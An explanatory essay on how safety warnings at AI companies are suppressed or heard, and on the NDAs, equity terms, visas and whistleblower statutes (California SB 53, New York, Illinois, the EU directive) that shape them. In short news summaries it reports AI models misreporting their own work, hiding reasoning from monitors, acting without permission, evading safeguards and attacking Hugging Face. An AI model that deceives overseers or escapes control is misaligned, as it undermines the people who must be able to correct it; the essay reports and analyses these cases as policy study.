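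A tester who has seen two colleagues report problems without result may leave the next one out of her report, or describe it so mildly that nobody needs to respond, even if nobody told her to. Small signals can have this effect. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The researchers were outsiders and could ignore the remark, but an employee who read it might well hesitate to report a flaw herself.

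Self-censorship is the hardest of these mechanisms to investigate because the file will contain a clean assessment and no objections, just like the file on a safe model.

### Lying and motivated reasoning

Some distorted assessments are lies, as when an assessor finds a dangerous capability but reports that she found none, or a manager deletes the result and certifies the file as complete. Others come from motivated reasoning, in which the assessor believes what she writes. She may rerun an unwelcome test three times to look for a mistake, but accept a welcome result immediately. Penalties and good records deter people who know they are lying, but have much less effect on someone who is sincerely wrong.

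Research on auditors suggests that sincere error is a large part of the problem. After a series of American accounting scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) described three experiments on how such conflicts affect what people privately believe.

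The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems for which the rules gave no clear solution. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would arise about four times in a hundred. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

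This gap appeared even though the client was imaginary and the auditors had no real fee at stake and nobody to answer to. They also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But the problems had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show which group judged better. Someone advising an investor may also have good reason to be stricter than someone checking compliance with accounting rules, and this could explain part of the gap.

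The second experiment tested whether people can set a role aside when they have a reason to. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The groups negotiated over a fictional company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent gave the researchers a private valuation and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the experts' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but they averaged $4.2 million below the experts.

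The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gain, and some hoped for further business from the client. None of this significantly changed the private valuations. In a third experiment with another 112 people, the agents either never met their clients, sat beside them, or spent a few minutes getting to know them. Closeness made no significant difference either, but the gap between the two sides' agents appeared again. The agents in that experiment were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

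Pay may still matter. Each combination of role and pay scheme in the second experiment had only about nine agents, too few to detect a modest effect, and the sums were a few dollars. A field trial that changed who paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is better evidence on the effect of pay. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud, and that the agents may have given biased private figures to stay consistent with what they had already told their clients.

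The agents had to take a side before anyone asked for their neutral opinion. An employee is in a similar position if she spends weeks writing the case that a model is ready for release and must then judge whether it is. The findings apply less well to a red-teamer, whose role probably pushes her towards alarm, if it biases her at all.

### What suppressed warnings cost

A simple calculation shows how much damage suppression can do. Suppose an honest assessor reviews 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. She flags 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. She therefore flags 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, and clears 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. Now suppose that pressure removes half of her flags at random, and the company treats those models as cleared.

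| | Honest reporting | Half the flags suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Safe models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 20 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Safe models cleared | 720 | 720 + 40 = 760 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 20 ÷ 740 = 2.7% | 110 ÷ 870 = 12.6% |

Suppression makes a cleared model almost five times as likely to be dangerous, although the assessor is just as skilled as before. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the size of the increase doesn't depend much on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, suppression would raise the chance that a cleared model is dangerous from 0.11% to 0.58%, again about five times.

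A manager who suppresses 130 flags cannot be overruling only false alarms, because only 80 of the flags are false alarms. Even if he suppressed all 80, he would also suppress 50 correct warnings, and 8% of the cleared models would be dangerous. If he suppressed only correct warnings, perhaps because they concerned the most capable and profitable models, the figure would reach 17%.

The employer loses information too. A chief executive who still trusts the 2.7% figure will expect about 24 dangerous models among the 870 cleared ones, when there are 110. Checking the flags that reach her won't reveal the problem, because 69% of them are correct in both cases. To find the dangerous models that were cleared, she would have to retest all 870.

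If she had instead received all 260 flags and openly overruled half of them at random, just as many dangerous models would have been released, on average. But she would have had a list of the 130 models whose flags she overruled, about 90 of them dangerous, and could have restricted those models or monitored them closely. An employer that wants to take more risk can therefore do so with less harm by overruling its assessors than by silencing them.

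### Warnings that OpenAI is said to have dismissed

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. Two employees also said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed them or acted too slowly.

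OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster".

The Times saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend only on what unhappy employees remember. If it is accurate, the executives replied to the warning with a deadline. A deadline may be a good reason to accept a risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is, so the reply didn't address the warning.

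It is unclear from the account whether better monitoring would have caught the models before they reached Hugging Face. After a disaster, reporters can usually find someone who predicted it, but they rarely hear about warnings that a company acted on or that proved groundless. The wider claim that OpenAI generally put security second is an allegation by employees and independent researchers. The Times also disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

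Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for Axios. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared company leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

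Two dozen sources in a news story can't show what share of staff agree with them, because the two companies employ thousands of people and those with the strongest worries are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The fear about profits is a prediction about what leaders will do, so it isn't evidence that anyone has overruled a warning. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could provide better evidence if it asked about events, such as whether a manager had removed a finding from the respondent's report in the past year.

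### Warnings that changed a release

In September 2026, concerns from OpenAI's own researchers stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in internal tests the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

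With this decision, OpenAI gave up the chance to launch a model with an improvement customers care about, just before its developer conference. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. A model that keeps going despite obstacles is also more likely to exceed its limits, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find.

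Still, this was a fairly easy warning to accept. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the safety problem was also a product defect. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny, having paused training of its most advanced models a few days earlier because one of them had got past new safeguards. And the decision applied only to the public release, although, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, and Jain said that the bar is particularly high for models that reach users.

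Smaller examples include OpenAI's decision in 2024 to hold back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features so it could continue its safety work on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the original Astra model in August 2026 because hackers might use it to outpace human defenders, and that Anthropic had by then stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems. But Anthropic stopped after disclosing breaches of its own, so the breaches may have influenced its decision more than any assessor did.

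The GPT-6.1 researchers had another advantage over the two employees who sent the emails, because they could point to test results that were worse than the previous model's. The employees complained that nobody was watching the tests closely enough. That is a warning that evidence is missing, and an executive who demands proof of danger will find that kind of warning the easiest to dismiss.

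## Confidentiality agreements, equity and visas as pressure

An employee whose warning gets no response may consider taking it outside the company. The consequences for her would depend partly on documents she signed when she joined, before she had anything to warn about, and partly on documents the company gives her when she leaves.

### How each restriction works

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a worker from revealing the company's private information. Workers usually sign one when they join, and it binds them during the job and after it. A non-disparagement clause forbids a worker from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true. Companies mostly put this clause in exit paperwork, so it usually applies only after employment ends.

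A former tester who signed only an NDA can say publicly that her old employer is reckless, but she can't disclose the internal test results that convinced her. A non-disparagement clause would bar her from saying it at all, even if she relied only on published news reports.

An exit agreement is a contract between a company and a departing employee. Usually the company offers something extra, such as severance pay, and the employee gives up her right to sue. The agreement is much more coercive if refusing to sign means losing something she has already earned. At AI companies, that could be equity, a stake in the company's value that employees receive as part of their pay. Equity vests in stages, with each portion becoming hers after she has stayed for a set time.

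An arbitration agreement moves disputes from the courts to a private arbitrator. Under OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement*, a person accepts arbitration by submitting a job application. The terms apply during and after employment, and they cover whistleblowing and retaliation claims. A single arbitrator decides each case without a jury. Workers can't combine their claims, and an award to one worker doesn't bind OpenAI in another's case. If the company fired five testers over the same warning, each would have to prove their case separately.

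The agreement also has terms that favour the worker. OpenAI pays nearly all the costs of arbitration, and the arbitrator must give written reasons and can award whatever an individual could win in court. Workers can still report to government agencies and talk about their retaliation claims. Arbitration therefore doesn't stop a tester from reporting a risk, but it may weaken her position if the company punishes her for it. Bills before Congress would bar companies from imposing arbitration clauses on AI whistleblowers in advance (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

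A visa can put pressure on a worker even if her contract doesn't mention speech. Many foreign staff can work in the United States only because their employer sponsors them. Holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. As Ganz and Koch point out, a whistleblower who has to leave will find it hard to pursue a retaliation claim. They write that non-citizens make up a large proportion of the AI workforce, but give no figure. They propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported conduct took place.

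Visa pressure lasts only as long as the worker depends on the sponsor. A well-known researcher might find a new sponsor within a week, but a junior tester whose former manager won't recommend her might not find one in time, and her family's right to stay may depend on hers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety, and he refused to sign its exit agreement. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that he disclosed the refusal on the discussion forum LessWrong on 11 May. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the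 company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

Vox published the terms on 17 May. Anyone who signed could never criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. When they joined, staff had agreed to sign a release within sixty days of leaving or lose their equity units, and few had thought much about that clause. The practice stayed hidden for years partly because the people who knew most about it had promised not to mention it.

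OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov's claim is not a court finding, and he was working for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made it.

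Vox's follow-up also described how OpenAI pressed people to sign. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox reported that some leavers had seven days to decide, and that OpenAI later threatened to block sales of equity instead of cancelling it. OpenAI was a private company, and its staff could sell their units only at sales it organised. A former employee shut out of those sales can't turn her units into money, so a promise not to cancel them protects her only if she can also sell them.

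On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It released former staff from existing clauses unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with making OpenAI back down, and the dates support this.

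It is hard to know how many people OpenAI released from its non-disparagement agreement. AIWI counts five who have confirmed their release publicly, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Most of the others may see no reason to announce their release. But as *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* explains, signers could not disclose that the agreement existed, so anyone still bound by it would also keep quiet.

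### The letter, the complaint and Anthropic

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

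1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to those bodies or to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

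The fourth principle requires the most of a company, because it would allow some confidential information to become public. The signatories limited this by accepting that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Even so, Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger protection for whistleblowers, don't recommend that American law protect disclosure to the public, because such protection has no precedent there.

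Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' specific allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer added that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is possible, but the allegations would be just as thin if the signatories had little more to tell. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April.

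In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted staff from raising concerns with regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that their letter to the SEC's chair was sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements. He also asked how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. AIWI reports no public outcome from the complaint, so it remains unsettled whether the agreements broke SEC rules.

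The affair also drew attention to Anthropic. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose the clauses. A commenter replied that the agreements he knew of had clearly forbidden it. Anthropic's version was milder than OpenAI's, since refusing to sign would have cost departing employees their severance pay but not equity they already owned.

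### Terms in 2026

OpenAI has published more of its rules than its competitors have. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the company promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports. Unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, counts as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public. A tester in San Francisco who gave a newspaper a document to warn of such a danger would probably be breaking company policy.

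AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, but warned that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

For the other companies, the best public comparison is a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. One of its measures is whether a company has made clear that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements don't block safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that, as of January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 because it had said so explicitly, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means the company had disclosed no such protection. Its contracts might still be harmless, but an employee considering speaking up would have to find a lawyer to read hers.

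A company can reverse any of these choices. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another developer could propose equally broad terms. They add that courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. She would have to pay for a defence, or find someone who would, before she learned whether the clause was valid.

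### What one engineer stands to lose

Ganz and Koch give a median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with equity making up 44–57% of it. That is $557,000 × 0.44 = $245,000 of equity a year at the low end, and $557,000 × 0.57 = $317,000 at the high end. If a grant vests evenly over four years and its value stays constant, the sums are:

| | Equity at 44% of pay | Equity at 57% of pay |
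|---|---|---|
| One year | $245,000 | $317,000 |
| Vested after two years | $490,000 | $635,000 |
| Whole four-year grant | $980,000 | $1,270,000 |

If the company fires her after two years, she keeps the vested half of her equity and loses the unvested half, which costs her between $490,000 and $635,000 even without any special clause. Under an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one, refusing to sign would put the vested half at risk too. Ending such agreements therefore removes only part of the pressure, because the company can still fire her before the rest vests.

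These numbers are rough. The pay data are self-reported, and Ganz and Koch give neither a source nor a sample size. The data cover engineers at one company, and safety researchers may earn more or less. A new employer might replace much of the lost equity, reducing the loss. But if the company's value tripled, the whole grant would be worth $2.9–3.8 million.

### What happens to people who speak up

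The best-known figures on whistleblowers' careers come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under duress or having their duties significantly changed as a result.

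The 82% is a poor estimate of the chance that any given whistleblower will suffer, because it comes from a few dozen cases at most and relies on the employees' own accounts. Like other fraud figures, it also covers only detected cases, so it would leave out an engineer who told her manager about a problem, saw it fixed and kept her job.

The same study suggests that money affects whether insiders come forward. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but if a possible reward encourages people to report fraud, the prospect of losing a million dollars probably keeps some of them silent.

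The named signatories of the 2024 letter have done much better than the fraud whistleblowers. AIWI's case study lists Neel Nanda as still leading a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler as working at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research organisations. Two others are harder to trace. One works at an undisclosed organisation and the other leads an open-source project.

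This is encouraging, but seven people are a small and unusual sample. Six had already left the company they were criticising, and they made general complaints rather than accusing a named manager of misconduct. They also had skills that competitors wanted. Outsiders can't tell what happened to the four anonymous signatories who still worked at OpenAI, and their experience would be more useful to a tester deciding whether to speak out.

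### Which secrets deserve protection

Nearly everybody thinks AI developers should keep some secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has a version of the model that the company can't monitor or withdraw. Details of the model's design, or architecture, could save a competitor years of research. An attacker who reads a description of an unrepaired security flaw knows where to break in. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and gives national security as a reason for binding former employees as well as current ones.

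A leak can create the harm the leaker wants to prevent. If a red-teamer published the exact prompts that made a model help with a pathogen, the public would learn that the danger was real, but the people most likely to misuse the prompts would also have them. Confidentiality can also help staff speak candidly inside a company, because they may stop writing down their doubts if they expect every memo to reach a newspaper.

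OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have cited the risk to trade secrets in opposing laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. Bullock and Arnold agree that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. But the argument is much stronger against public disclosure than against a confidential report to a regulator that can keep the information safe.

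One way to test a restriction is to ask what the company would lose if it dropped that restriction but kept its other rules. Without a duty to keep model weights and security flaws confidential, it could lose the model itself. Dropping a non-disparagement clause would expose no secrets, because the NDA would still cover them, and defamation law would still cover damaging falsehoods, so the clause mainly prevents criticism. A rule against mentioning the agreement also mainly prevents criticism, since it hides only the company's own terms.

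The way OpenAI tied vested equity to an exit agreement also fails the test. A company might defend taking equity from someone who stole its weights, since no damages payment could undo the theft. But under OpenAI's terms, people who had leaked nothing could also lose their equity for declining to promise silence. Arbitration does little for secrecy either, because judges can seal sensitive evidence. The best argument for it is that it may be quicker and cheaper. A worker's dependence on her employer for a visa protects no secrets. An employer can't change immigration law, but it could keep a sponsored worker on the payroll while someone independent investigates her complaint.

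Mutual non-disparagement agreements are harder to judge. A worker leaving after a dispute may want her old managers to promise not to criticize her to future employers, and may be willing to promise the same in return. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept their mutual agreements in force in 2024, and some may cover the disputes that outsiders would most want to hear about. An exception for safety concerns would let both sides keep most of what they bargained for.

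NDAs raise the most difficult problem because a broad definition of confidential information can cover both a model's weights and the fact that a manager cancelled a safety test. A tester can usually report the cancellation without revealing anything an attacker could use. Reporting what the test would have found is riskier, since a novice could learn what to ask the model just from knowing which step it helps with. A well-drafted NDA would let the tester disclose the cancellation and take the technical details to an authority able to protect them.

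## Which safety reports the law protects

An NDA that lets a tester take technical details to an authority protects her from a lawsuit for breach of contract, but it doesn't stop her employer from firing her. If she is employed at will, she also needs a statute that forbids firing someone for the kind of report she made.

Whistleblower statutes differ on who may report, what the report must be about, who may receive it, and how sure the reporter must be. A protected disclosure is a report that meets all four of a statute's conditions. An engineer with proof of a crime can still lose protection by sending it to a newspaper, because American statutes usually list only managers and public authorities as recipients.

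Suppose an evaluator on a developer's biology team finds that an unreleased model gives novices serious help with a dangerous pathogen. She tells her manager. Three weeks later the company still plans to release the model with the same weak safeguards, so she tells a regulator. The company then fires her, and nobody has broken a law.

### When reporting is the job

The evaluator's report to her manager is duty speech, since testing models is her job. If the company fires her over it, its lawyers can argue that she was doing her paid work when she ran the test and reported the result, and so was not whistleblowing.

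The argument has some merit, because employers must be able to judge their staff's work. If every test report were a protected disclosure, a careless tester could threaten to sue whenever her manager reassigned her. But if the law did not protect reports made as part of the job, a salesperson who stumbled on the pathogen result would be better protected than the evaluator employed to look for it. The evaluator would also have a reason to go to a regulator early, since an outside report is less clearly part of her job.

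Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) is the leading American case on speech that is part of an employee's job. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, concluded that the affidavit behind a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the prosecution. His supervisors went ahead with the case. He said they then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The majority held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from their employer's discipline.

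Garcetti would matter to a tester at a government institute, but it doesn't decide the case of a tester at a private company, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The private tester's protection depends on statutes, and on whether judges read an exception for job duties into them. Minnesota's Supreme Court came close to doing so in Kidwell v. Sybaritic (2010), in which a company's general counsel lost his job after emailing managers about conduct he thought illegal. The lead opinion found no blanket exception for job duties in the state's whistleblower statute, but still ruled against him because he had sent the email to advise the company rather than to expose wrongdoing.

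Most federal whistleblowers must show that their disclosure contributed to the harm they suffered, but federal employees whose job is to investigate wrongdoing must prove "actual retaliation", which is harder. In March 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced a bill, in *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*, that would apply the easier test to investigators too. In the same release, Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, claimed that no other American whistleblower law gives weaker protection to reports made as part of someone's job. That may be true of the wording of statutes, but the Minnesota case shows that courts can produce a similar result.

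Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". That wording took effect in January 2014, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* points out that many California courts had already read the older version that way.

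### California's two statutes

Section 1102.5 protects public and private employees who report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. Our evaluator meets every condition except this one, so the section doesn't protect either of her reports.

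Under the section, a company can't defeat a claim by showing that its managers already knew about the problem. Justice Liu explained this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a California Supreme Court case about a nightclub employee who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. This rule helps testers, whose findings often confirm what colleagues already suspect.

SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, took effect in January 2026 and fills part of the gap that section 1102.5 leaves. It protects a "covered employee" who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to address the issue. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and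 substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The evaluator clearly qualifies, and the company could hardly argue that she was only doing her job, since the statute protects her because of that job. A product engineer who noticed the same behaviour might not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundary ambiguous. Early drafts covered contractors and all employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer might still get some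 contractors covered under the final text.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
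- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so the evaluator's report falls outside it if the model only repeats a published laboratory manual. She has a good case if the model helps a novice past a step that manuals don't explain, though the company could argue that the help was useful but not "expert-level". She should compare the model's answers with public sources before she reports, as a careful tester would do anyway.

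The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion excludes some serious events. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of a test and reach Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect her if she told a government body. SB 53 would have protected her only if she reasonably believed that the harm could reach the threshold, and nobody has suggested that the actual attack came close to it.

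SB 53 also expands what employees can report under section 1102.5 by making more conduct illegal. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in any role can report a breach of these rules as a violation of state law. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold described a company that learns its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. They thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law. Today the misrepresentation alone would probably violate SB 53.

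An evaluator who can cite a broken commitment in the company's own framework is therefore better protected than one who can cite only a danger. But this gives developers a reason to write vaguer commitments. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned of a similar effect when state advisers seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if a company had violated its own policies. SB 53 reduces the problem by also protecting some reports of danger that involve no violation.

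Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a permanent workplace notice or by sending each employee a written notice at least once a year, which the employee must acknowledge. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute lacks a proper time limit for claims and a proper set of remedies, which leaves courts to fill in important details.

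### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, fits the evaluator better than either California law. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and protects reports whether or not they are part of the worker's job duties.

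Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Our evaluator told her manager three weeks earlier, so the dispute would be about whether that was long enough. She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent and serious danger, or that her supervisor already knows and won't act.

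New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. But section 740 also covers reports of illegal conduct, so it could protect a New York employee who reports a developer for breaking the Act.

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality. Illinois is another exception. Bullock and Arnold explain in their comments on the California report that the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The worker needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable belief. Under a reasonable-belief test, a court compares an evaluator's inference with what someone with her expertise would have concluded. Good faith mainly requires sincerity, so an honest evaluator who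 misread her data has a better chance of protection in Illinois than in New York. Illinois's frontier safety bill, SB 315, matters less to her than this Act, which already covers danger reports from workers in any industry.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Koch advised the office on the channel, which he and Ganz describe in their guide as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

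A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. She may go to an authority without telling her employer first. As Ganz and Koch note, the directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. Unlike most American law, it also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

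The directive can protect the evaluator even if nobody has broken a law, because it also covers breaches that are very likely to occur and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with safeguards the company knows are weak would probably break that requirement, so it is hard to assume in Europe that everything was legal. The evaluator's protection depends on whether a court agrees that she had reasonable grounds to expect a breach.

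Her protection also depends on where she works, because the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. Many frontier testers work in the United States. An evaluator in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but she can't expect a California court to enforce a German or Irish employment right. SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient, so she might not have the protection she would have had by writing to the attorney general.

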